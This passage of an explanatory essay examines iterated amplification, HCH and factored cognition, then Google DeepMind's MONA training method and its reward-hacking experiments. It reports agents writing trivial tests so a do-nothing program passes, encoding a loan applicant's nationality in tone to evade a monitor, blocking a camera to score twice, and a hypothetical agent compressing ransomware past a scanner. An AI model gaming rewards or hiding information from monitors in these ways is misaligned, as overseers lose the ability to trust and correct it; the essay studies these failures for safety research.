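However, the story as told is a weak objection to an amplified team. One copy could be assigned to ask how someone might do harm with each new design, and by Wentworth's own account GPT-N would then have mentioned the bomb. His argument needs a danger that no such general question would reveal. The top copy could ask other copies which questions it should ask, and they could pass the request further down. But Wentworth argues that some copy eventually has to write a list itself, and he sees no reason to expect that list to be complete. An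 observer who has overlooked the same thing as the team will not notice the omission by watching it work.

Wentworth admits that all this is equally true of one person thinking alone. We have only our own reasoning to rely on, and we can't step outside it to look for what it misses. He therefore makes an exception for a simulation in which people reflect for a very long time in the ordinary way, because this does as well as we would have done anyway. The admission weakens his case more than he suggests. If every reasoner may miss a crucial question, the objection counts against amplification only if amplification misses more of them than ordinary reflection does. The regress of questions about questions gives no reason to think it does, but the laser example gives some, since copies with little context are badly placed to notice what lies between their tasks.

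### A client who cannot judge the expert

In 2023 Wentworth extended the argument to people who hope that AI will do AI safety research for them. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet of paper no more than two lines can all be perpendicular to one another, but the expert can't make the client see that the request is impossible. An obliging expert might ignore the literal request and guess what the client needs, while a less scrupulous one might deliver something that looks right and hide the faults.

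On this view, the main obstacle is the client's ignorance, which a better expert does not remove. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a plausible fraud can't reliably hire an expert, and probably can't tell who would choose well for them either. The client often doesn't notice when the work has gone wrong, and so doesn't know to correct it next time. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on human approval has the same weakness, because an overseer who can't recognise expert work will not consistently reward it.

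A later review of the essay replied that checking an idea is generally easier than coming up with it. If this were mostly false, open debate would be useless, and a researcher who made AI safe could not convince anyone else that they had. The review still conceded two points to Wentworth. An AI that learns to explain itself well on subjects where people can test its explanations may still explain itself badly on the one subject where they can't. And a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and get a reckless plan that it would willingly follow.

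Wentworth's own remedy is for the client to understand more, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. Amplification is supposed to produce such a client, because the person who scores the answer can ask the copies to explain the subject, point out ambiguities and say what is impossible. Twenty minutes with a copy should be enough to resolve the seven lines example. The difficulty returns in subjects where every explanation depends on a dozen earlier ones, because the person scoring the answer doesn't have time to go through them all.

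### Fermat's last theorem in one-hour shifts

Mathematics is such a subject. In 2020 somebody asked on the forum LessWrong how iterated amplification could exceed human abilities, and one respondent used Fermat's last theorem as an example. The respondent imagined an enormous tree of copies of a person with median mathematical ability, each experiencing no more than one hour. They would be "rather surprised" if the tree produced a valid proof, and would expect any proof it did find to be an easy one that everybody had missed.

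A defender replied that the person being copied doesn't have to be the median person. Christiano had argued that some people might become arbitrarily competent in such a tree even if others could not. The objector then proposed copying Euclid, with a few hours for each copy, and still expected failure. Modern mathematics builds concepts on top of other concepts, and in some areas a copy would spend all its time reading the definitions. If there are large unexplored branches of mathematics, today's mathematicians would have the same problem with them. The objector also doubted that the threshold for becoming arbitrarily competent would fall between the median person and an unusually clever one, because that gap is small in absolute terms.

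The objection could be right about the tree even if Zhu's ladder of IQs correctly shows that one person would eventually prove the theorem alone. A large enough tree contains as many hours as that person would need, so the difference is memory. The person could spend the first thousand years learning algebra and still know it afterwards, whereas each copy in the tree starts with what the original person knew and has an hour to absorb anything else.

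The shared memory of strong HCH would help, but not if a copy has only one hour and needs three hours of reading to understand a result. Longer shifts would solve that, and the objector chose the one-hour limit, but they would also make each training example take more human time to produce.

The tree does have one way to find a proof without any insight, which is for the copies to write out every possible string of symbols and check each one line by line. There are about 10¹³⁰ strings of just a hundred symbols from an alphabet of twenty, so only HCH in its unlimited form could do this. The objector saw a danger there too, because some of the strings would be persuasive messages rather than proofs, and a copy who read one might pass it up the tree. Wentworth made a similar point with a tree in which each person acts as a single transistor and the whole runs an AI program. Such a tree could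 be very capable, but human judgement would have no part in what it did.

Christiano's answer to the worry about insight also relies on search, but combines it with training. Another participant had asked whether amplification could reproduce the sort of idea that comes suddenly after months of thought. Christiano replied that if an AI trained on rewards can learn to be creative, so can an amplified system, by alternating between search and training as AlphaGo Zero does. The hard part, he said, is to do this without introducing optimisation for the wrong things. So he did not think a lack of insight would stop the team, but he thought the obvious way of supplying it might be unsafe.

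AI systems have since done a large piece of divided work on this theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken eleven days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematics. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Humans wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

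The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform tracks which theorems depend on which, so many agents can work in parallel. This is the kind of interface that Wentworth calls scarce. To use a theorem, an agent needs only its statement, because the computer has already checked the proof.

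But the agents were formalising, which means putting known mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Human mathematicians had supplied the main ideas in the 1990s, and Claude had learned from far more mathematics than a person of median ability ever sees. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads the human effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself. The Next Web reported his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result is good evidence that many workers can handle an argument of this depth together once somebody has found it. But the objector claimed that the tree would never find the argument, and the eleven days of work are not evidence for or against that claim. Wentworth, too, had always been more hopeful about dividing mathematics than about dividing anything that involves the real world.

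People can also settle a theorem by thought alone. But a team forecasting the weather a month ahead lacks the measurements it needs, because small errors in them grow quickly, and no amount of discussion among the copies can supply them. Running an experiment, where possible, often takes much less effort than working out the answer. Wentworth said that he would be far more optimistic about a tree of copies if they could run experiments.

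### What companies and bureaucracies show

Wentworth's main evidence is large organisations, which divide mental work every day. He disagrees with the common assumption that bureaucracies work badly because their staff pursue their own interests. In the ones he has known, most people were trying to help. The start-ups where he worked had about twenty people, few of whom sought personal credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Some bureaucracies, such as government intelligence services, exist to inform a decision-maker at the top, much as HCH would, and he has not found them any less dysfunctional than the rest.

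Unlike the members of any of these organisations, HCH's members are identical and want the same thing. Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH, thought this might matter a great deal. Economists explain the inefficiencies of firms and markets by the conflicting interests of the people in them, and removing the conflict from their models removes most of the inefficiency. Dai asked why shared values and an unlimited supply of free labour would still not be enough.

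Wentworth answered that people who agree on their aims still need to find out what trade-offs they face. Another participant gave the example of a shared house during the pandemic, where residents had spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid, and most of the negotiation stopped. The residents already trusted one another to be honest, so the price was useful for the information it carried. Dai accepted that finding out such trade-offs takes detailed work, but pointed out that HCH has free labour to do it.

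Rohin Shah gave further reasons why the comparison might fail. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, but the members of an amplified team are all copies of one model, so its designers could work out an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted this and said that anyone relying on it should be testing it on people now. Shah also argued that if each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth was not persuaded, because in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and one can defend any idea by supposing that things change at some enormous size. Shah agreed that size is a reason for hope only if a somewhat larger team already does somewhat better than a smaller one.

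Ordinary experience gives the defenders more support on that point. Companies keep hiring, presumably because another employee is usually worth something, even if each adds less than the one before. One software developer guessed from a handful of projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that a hundred people achieve ten times as much as one. If this held for 2¹⁰⁰ copies, they would achieve 2⁵⁰ times as much as one, or about a thousand trillion times. The rule can't be trusted that far outside its range, but it shows that a team can be very inefficient without its output reaching a ceiling. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can trivially match one person by letting one of them do the whole job. Factored cognition needs them to succeed when none does a large share of the work, and company revenues don't show whether they can.

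The comparison with companies makes HCH look better than it should in one respect, memory. Employees have years to learn what their colleagues are doing. The engineer with the laser said that everybody on a team of ten has to keep explaining things to everybody else, and that the project would collapse if a hundred people replaced them and each spent a tenth of the time. Suppose the job takes 1,000 hours of work and each pair of members needs a two-hour conversation.

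| Team | Hours each member has | Hours each member spends in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 100 | 18 |
| 100 people | 10 | 198 |

The larger team would run out of time long before its members understood one another. A tree avoids this because each copy talks only to the copy above it and the few below. But so little communication is enough only if the work has been divided in the right places, and Wentworth doubts that people can find those places.

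A large tree also creates a danger that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A copy deep in the tree might abandon its task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and give an argument. The copies above will pass the message on if they find the argument compelling, whether or not it is true. If one copy in a million writes such a message, a tree with a trillion copies will contain a million of them, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people find hardest to resist. Wentworth thought that copies of himself would watch for this, but added that most people probably believe the same of their own copies and that most of them are probably wrong.

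Organisations provide good evidence that dividing work takes a lot of extra effort, and some evidence that large groups lose sight of what they were asked to do. They provide weaker evidence on whether identical copies following a well-tested procedure would reach a limit, because no organisation has ever been staffed by such copies.

### Settings that do not fit together

Yudkowsky's general complaint is that the scheme has many free variables and that he has never seen a consistent set of values for them that makes the whole scheme work. Whenever he raised an objection, Christiano's answer dealt with part of it but seemed to make another difficulty worse. Three of the variables illustrate the complaint.

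| Variable | Trouble at a high setting | Trouble at a low setting |
|---|---|---|
| How exactly the model imitates a person | Building it takes an AI that is already dangerously powerful | Faults that no human can detect may slip in |
| How long each copy works | Trainers cannot collect enough examples | No copy learns enough to follow what the team is doing |
| How able each copy is | The model is harder to build | The team may run a process that none of its members understands |

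He was most interested in how exact the imitation was. He liked perfect imitation because a perfect copy of a decent person is as decent as the original. It would also avoid a problem he expects in ordinary training. If one wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and does nothing else, it is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to be sure that it is not also using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. A perfect copy of an honest programmer would not add code to send those signals, but a copy that is only good enough to fool a human examiner might add anything the examiner would miss.

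Christiano answered these points between the paragraphs of Yudkowsky's text. He agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible and said that his approach did not depend on it. He also did not claim that a whole made of well-meaning parts must itself be well-meaning. He thought an AI goes wrong because particular pressures in its training push it towards the wrong things. He wanted to begin with weak agents that are free of such pressures, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. Yudkowsky doubted that short-lived copies of modest ability could ever invent an advanced method of optimisation. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about whether mental work can be divided, and hoped to resolve it by experiments on simple tasks.

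He proposed two further tools against hidden additions like the transmitter. A smarter overseer with some access to the model's inner workings would look for undesirable side effects in the model's behaviour, and other methods would search for situations where it might behave badly. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He wrote that if someone persuaded him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

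These replies settle one of the variables by giving up exact imitation, but they depend heavily on the overseer, which has to be smarter than the model it inspects. Christiano expected amplification itself to produce such an overseer, one round at a time. If the work stops dividing well at some round, the team will no longer be smarter than the model it is training. Wentworth's objection would then concern safety as well as ability, because there would be no overseer able to find the transmitter.

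## The case for keeping AI to what its overseers can recognise

An amplified team may stop improving at some point, and developers could accept the same limit for the AI. They would train it only towards actions whose merit the overseer can foresee, so it would never learn good behaviour beyond that limit. Christiano once illustrated the choice with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The operators can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, they permanently give up a large class of things the AI could do.

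Christiano hoped to avoid this choice by enabling the overseer to follow the argument, or at least judge it. A more cautious approach is to reject the design, then ask how much we lose through such rejections and how to reduce that loss.

### Acting on approval

This answer goes back to Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, in which Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with an agent that pursues a goal. To reward such an agent for outcomes, an overseer would in principle have to judge the whole future it brings about, whereas Hugh only has to judge the next action. Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and overseers and improving both together, as iterated amplification does.

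No other procedure would produce actions that Hugh rates more highly. Christiano conceded that Arthur still falls short of an ideal agent, which might do things whose consequences Hugh would welcome but could not anticipate. In a game of chess, Hugh might prefer a solid defensive move to a sacrifice that wins thirty moves later. Arthur then plays the defensive move, even if he has worked out the win. Hugh's understanding of chess limits Arthur's play, and making Arthur a stronger player would not remove that limit.

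### Rewarding the forecast instead of the result

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, turned this idea into a training method and tested it (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *MONA*, addresses reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want if they understood it. It focuses on hacks that need at least two steps together, with no single step enough alone. People find these harder to notice because each step can look harmless and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

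MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what comes of it.
3. This forecast, added to any immediate reward, becomes the whole reward for the action.
4. The training algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely, but passes no reward back from later steps to earlier ones.

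Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the largest total reward, r₁ + … + r_T, over all the steps of the task, often with less weight on later rewards. MONA favours the action with the largest rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer when the agent takes it.

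Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that is given the task of making money using a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware. Its developers did not foresee this, but they probably already scan all outgoing code, so they would catch it. If they also train the agent against the scanner, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code, because code that gets past the scanner makes more money later. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by compressing the code, since the overseer sees no use in it. This holds even if the overseer has never thought of the danger.

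An action earns no extra reward for a purpose the overseer can't see, whether that purpose is good or bad, so the method doesn't depend on the overseer spotting bad plans. If compressing the code were the first step of a brilliant and harmless plan, MONA would give the agent no reason to learn that plan either.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they built to invite reward hacking. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

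In one environment, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. This score counted a tenth as much as the program's score. Suppose an agent can pass six out of ten demanding tests, or all ten if the tests are trivial. Leaving out some small penalties, its total is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with demanding tests and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, only the score for the tests counts at the first step. That score is 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to change its tests.

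The ordinary agent learned to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across the experiment, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction affected the training in subtle ways.

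In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's finances 70 per cent of the time and their nationality every time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

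The MONA agent came close to 0.4, while the ordinary agent exceeded it without alerting the monitor, because it had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summaries made the Welsh applicant's finances seem sound and the English applicant's seem precarious. When the researchers swapped nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still encoded it in the tone, probably because the model already tended to avoid the subject.

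The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can then push both in and collect two rewards. The overseer's forecasts came from a policy that does the task as intended. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. He also ran a small experiment that replaced the exact forecasts with simple trained classifiers.

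| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned forecasts, the agent stopped cheating but mostly failed at the task. Heath, an independent researcher whose paper has not been peer-reviewed, warns against reading much into this result. His best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. With more training, the agent might learn the task or start blocking the camera.

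These experiments show that cutting the link between later rewards and earlier actions can prevent a hack that ordinary training teaches. They give little evidence of how much useful behaviour MONA would give up, because the researchers designed each environment so that the only strategy the overseer would not expect was a bad one. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a set of auctions in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but didn't settle on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

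### Where the forecasts can come from

Approval has to reflect how good a plan seems to the overseer, not what happened when somebody carried it out, even though trying an action is an obvious way to improve a forecast. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which they did not train further, and based their approval of the summary on the result of that copy's decision. The agent soon learned to sway the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

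This limits the help an amplified team can use. Wentworth wanted copies that could run experiments, but experimenting on the agent's own proposal would make approval depend on the proposal's outcome, which MONA avoids. The team can still reason about the proposal, and can spend a lot of time and resources doing so because this happens during training. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and whole research projects as possible sources of approval.

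Farquhar and colleagues expect approval to be safest when overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive approach, because the overseers must be able to complete the whole plan. If they ask only whether the action will be useful to the agent, they can approve plans they would never have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second approach often to be the right one.

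They could also delegate the forecast to someone more capable, such as an amplified team, but its members must forecast the right thing. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and not mention that the lender would object. The overseer would then reward the hack because the traders were perceptive enough to predict the high reward.

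### Rivals who reward results

The main objection to this concerns competitiveness, the requirement that a safe AI be about as capable and as cheap as an unsafe one built by similar means. Suppose two companies design particle accelerators. One rewards its AI for designs that work, and the other for designs that its overseers expect to work. If no overseer would have expected the best design to work, only the first company can get it. Christiano thinks competition would push developers far towards the most effective AI, because faster technological progress tends to bring a larger share of resources. In his view, people who could be sure of keeping what they own could take their time developing AI.

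Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA gets less measured reward almost by definition, since only ordinary training maximises the total, and they doubt that it could find a move like AlphaGo's move 37. For the systems of early 2025 they recommended better monitoring instead, and would have used MONA only in special cases, such as when a developer could not tolerate even rare hidden failures. When a reader asked why companies were not already using the method, one of the researchers answered that companies would probably not want to, because there was little serious reward hacking.

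That judgement may not last. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argued in a series of lectures that current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. If he is right, some of the advantage of rewarding results is an illusion, as in the programming experiment, where the agent with the higher score was the worse programmer.

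A company might discover this for itself. One of the researchers imagined an AI that learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The programs later fail in use, and the company blames bad luck. If the company also tried MONA, it might find that the resulting code causes fewer faults, and switch for commercial reasons. But this depends on the company discovering the faults while it can still trace them to the training. It also doesn't help with the accelerator, where the unexpected design really is better.

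Another reply is that many tasks can be done well using only behaviour that overseers can recognise as good. A lender wants decisions it can defend, and may be willing to give up accuracy that depends on the applicant's nationality. Some people who work on AI safety go further and argue that a safe AI needs to take only one action that greatly improves the world's position, and that humans could understand such an action. This would remove most of the disadvantage of limiting AI to what overseers can recognise, but it assumes that such an action exists and that the safe AI's developers reach that point before a less careful rival does. Competition will also be strongest where surprising strategies bring the most advantage, so tasks that don't need them are a poor guide to what developers will do elsewhere.

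Coordination could reduce the pressure to move quickly, since a developer loses less by rejecting the accelerator if its rivals have agreed to reject such designs too. Christiano guessed that without this pressure the problem might be about a third as large. Some of the problem would remain because most people want better things soon, whatever others do.

An agreement not to reward AI systems for results would also be hard to check, because two companies may sell similar products but reward their systems quite differently. In a discussion of MONA, a reader suggested that developers reveal enough about their training for outsiders to notice failures caused by rewarding long-term results. One of the researchers replied that this would require a drastic increase in openness, which would conflict with security and commercial secrecy. Checking an agreement not to reward results would probably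 face the same difficulty.

### What a larger team buys

The remaining reply is to improve the overseer, and here the cautious position needs amplification. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how much a better overseer can achieve. Let π be the policy of some expert, and let the approval for each action be the exact value of what would follow if the expert took over afterwards. Then a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point:

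V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s) for every state s.

The agent does at least as well as the expert because the expert's own choice is always among its options, and it departs from that choice only for an action that the forecast rates at least as highly. If the expert is an amplified team, the agent at least matches the team, and may surpass it by proposing actions the team would not have found. The second result is that the agent loses no performance if the forecasts come from an optimal policy. Both results require exact forecasts, and a real team would make mistakes.

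Some invented numbers for the accelerator show how the loss depends on the team. The AI can propose a familiar design worth 7, a brilliant one worth 10 or a flawed one worth 2, and it learns to propose the one with the highest forecast.

| Overseer | Forecast for the familiar design | Forecast for the brilliant design | Forecast for the flawed design | What the AI proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
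| One engineer | 7 | 4 | 8 | The flawed design |
| Small team | 7 | 6 | 3 | The familiar design |
| Large team | 7 | 9 | 2 | The brilliant design |

With the small team, the developer gives up 3 points of value compared with the best design, and with the large team it gives up nothing. The loss doesn't shrink steadily as the team improves. The small team sees more merit in the brilliant design than the engineer does, but this makes no difference until the team's forecast for that design passes 7. A team of any size may also miss some of the merit, for example when it depends on knowledge that nobody can put into words.

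On this view, amplification doesn't have to reach every good behaviour to be worth having. The AI can learn any behaviour the team can recognise as good, even if no single person would have seen its value. Caution means forgoing the good behaviours the team can't recognise, but a larger team misses fewer of them as long as the extra copies improve its forecasts.

But a weak overseer can also reduce safety, as the engineer's forecasts show. The flawed design wins because a single proposal fooled the engineer, and MONA does not protect against hacks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its next action. Smaller steps would make each action easier to judge, but they might have to be very small for an AI far more capable than people. The overseer could also let the AI explain its design before giving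 a forecast. That might help a team see merit it would otherwise miss, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can make single-step hacking more likely, because the AI learns to give explanations that win approval, whether or not they are sound.

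## Whether a team can understand what no member understands

Specialists in a hospital can pool their knowledge because each understands part of the treatment. Christiano thought the usual ways of organising collaboration mostly don't address the harder case, where the work depends on a single idea that no member of the team can understand.

### A textbook that none of its authors could follow

In Christiano's test case, copies of a person who has never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each copy lasts a single day, and Christiano points out that there may be no way to teach such a person the theory in that time. If so, the team has to write the book even though no member understands the theory. The understanding would have to be spread over many copies, which would still have to write sentences that explain the theory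 correctly.

To divide the work by chapter, someone has to know which ideas depend on which, and that is already a good part of understanding the theory. Dividing it by sentence has a similar problem. Suppose a copy has to write whether a clock in free fall between two nearby events records more or less time than a clock that takes another route. It can ask a colleague and get a one-word answer, "more". The copy can then write a true sentence without knowing why it is true, whether the reader is ready for it, or which misunderstanding the next sentence should prevent. An editor could catch such faults at the end, but only if the editor understands general relativity.

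Some of the mathematics is easier to divide among the team. A copy who has never met calculus can find out how steeply the curve y = x² rises at x = 3 by taking smaller and smaller steps along it. A step of 0.1 gives a slope of 6.1, a step of 0.01 gives 6.01 and a step of 0.001 gives 6.001. Another copy, who sees only these three results, will guess that the slope is 6. A team could work out rules for slopes this way and write them down.

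But general relativity builds many such ideas on one another. Slopes lead to slopes in several directions, then to a rule for measuring distances in curved space-time, and then to curvature itself, which in four dimensions takes 4⁴ = 256 numbers to write out (only 20 of them are independent). A separate copy could calculate each number, but none of the copies would know what the numbers mean for a falling body, which the book has to explain.

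Spreading the understanding therefore takes more than storing facts. Each copy has to find the earlier results relevant to its piece, use them without learning how others obtained them, and leave results that the next copy can use in the same way. The resulting sentences have to be as good as those of an author who sees the whole.

### Handing on more than one copy can read

The simplest remedy is for workers to leave notes for one another. Ought, a research organisation, studied how people divide up mental work. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a hypothetical team whose workers have fifteen minutes each. Notes help only if the next worker can read them in that time, and the same limit applies to questions workers ask one another. Such a team could not even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could tell the first worker in fifteen minutes what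 was on the list.

Pointers remove this difficulty. A pointer is a short label for something stored elsewhere. A worker might see "What is #1 times #2?" instead of "What is 351 times 5,019?", and could either open the labels or pass them on unopened. A worker can receive a long book as its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Christiano also let copies point to other copies. If one copy has spent hours on a chapter, another can pass on a pointer to that copy, and whoever receives it can ask that copy further questions. Nobody can store and restart a real person, so for trials with human workers Ought suggests that a new worker take over with the previous worker's written notes.

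Christiano's fuller scheme adds a large memory that every copy can use, and lets any copy run a program on its contents. The original question goes into this memory too, and the copy in charge learns only where to find it. Ought considers a further improvement, in which all work stays open to revision. If somebody corrected the definition of curvature in chapter 3, the system would mark every chapter that relies on it as out of date, and other copies would revise those chapters. It is unclear how the system should choose what to revise next, and every extra call to a worker could introduce a mistake.

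AI developers have since built something similar. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system that keeps a long prompt outside the language model, as part of an environment the model works in. The system could handle inputs longer than the 272,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) that OpenAI's GPT-5 can take in at once.

All this gives a copy access to information, but the copy still has to understand what it opens. Christiano's preferred scheme, meta-execution, divides that step among many copies. Suppose a copy would normally read the request "Rewrite this paragraph on curvature" and decide what to do next. In meta-execution, the system instead asks a tree of copies what a worker who has received #1 should do. Opening #1 shows "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Opening #2 shows a word that starts with letter #4, and #4 turns out to be "R". The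 copies open as much as they need and agree on an action for the imaginary worker. A team now makes each small decision that one copy used to make, so in principle thousands of copies can work on a paragraph that is too hard for any of them. Ought also sees a protective use, since a text that would mislead someone who read it whole may do less harm in fragments.

This may not get the textbook written, because the tree still ends in people who make decisions about fragments. Asking whether people who each see a few words can together understand a paragraph is much the same as asking whether people who each see a paragraph can together understand a theory.

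### Why memory makes such a difference

The remedies do have one large, provable effect in HCH, the unlimited tree of human copies. The basic version, weak HCH, allows only questions and answers, while strong HCH adds direct communication and shared memory. According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, but Christiano came to use the name for the strong one.

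Strong HCH can carry out any computation that finishes, because it can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The machine has a long tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that rests on one cell, and a fixed table of rules. One rule might be "In state 3, if the cell contains 0, write 1, move right and go to state 5." A copy in strong HCH needs the table, the current state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the tape on either side of the head. It applies one rule and asks another copy to continue. Each copy's work takes about a minute, however long the tape has become.

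A copy in weak HCH has no pointers, so it could pass on a tape only by writing the whole thing into its question, which is infeasible for a billion cells. The copies can instead ask about one cell at a time. What cell 12 contained after step 500 depends only on what it contained after step 499 and on what the head did in step 500. So a copy asks a few short questions about step 499, the copies below ask about step 498, and so on back to the start, where the contents are known. The questions stay short even for extremely long computations, because a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

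Eventually the step number becomes too long to write. More generally, if no question can be longer than a thousand characters, there are only finitely many possible questions, and every copy responds to the same question in the same way. A chain with more links than there are possible questions must therefore repeat one, and from there it would loop forever. In strong HCH, "continue from #1" can refer to something different each time, so repeating those words can still move the work forward.

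### What the complexity results say

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n³. Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used these ideas to estimate how far a weak judge could supervise a strong AI. They mainly studied debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfectly played debates of polynomial length give the right answer. Amplification corresponds to another definition of PSPACE, based on questions nested to a polynomial depth. They therefore expected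 the two methods to be about equally capable in theory.

A small formula shows how trivial steps can be combined. Let x, y and z each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and consider the statement "There is an x such that for every y there is a z for which 'x or y' is true and z differs from y." Eight copies each check whether the condition holds for one combination of values. Four more copies each combine two of these reports.

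| x | y | Does it hold for z = 0? | Does it hold for z = 1? | Is there a suitable z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

Another copy looks at the two rows for x = 0 and reports failure, since one of them has no suitable z. The copy that looks at the rows for x = 1 reports success. The copy at the top needs only one success, so it answers that the statement is true. Fifteen copies took part, arranged like the small game tree earlier, and none of them had to think about the whole statement. With a hundred letters instead of three, the lowest level would need about 10³⁰ copies, but the tree would be only about a hundred levels deep and each copy's job would still be easy. Every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula of this kind. These problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the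 number of turns, and counting all the prime numbers up to a given length.

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended the analysis to other methods. He first proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, with copies that pass the whole tape along. In a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), he used questions about single cells to show that it reaches further. His updated list includes these results:

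| Class | Problems in the class | Method that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person who works alone |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Weak HCH; approval-based amplification |
| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Strong HCH |

Each class contains the ones above it. The proofs give lower bounds, so a method might be able to solve problems outside the class listed in its row. Weak HCH goes beyond PSPACE here because Hubinger allows the tree to be exponentially deep, whereas Irving and colleagues considered trees of polynomial depth.

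A recent theorem about language models that call themselves has much the same form. According to *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model that can attend to an amount of text S can carry out computations whose length is exponential in S, because unfinished calls are stored outside the text it attends to. But recursion does not shorten the text that a single call must read. If a sentence about curvature in the textbook makes sense only to somebody who has a hundred pages in mind at once, the theorem does not show how to make it understandable to somebody with fewer pages in mind.

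### What the proofs leave out

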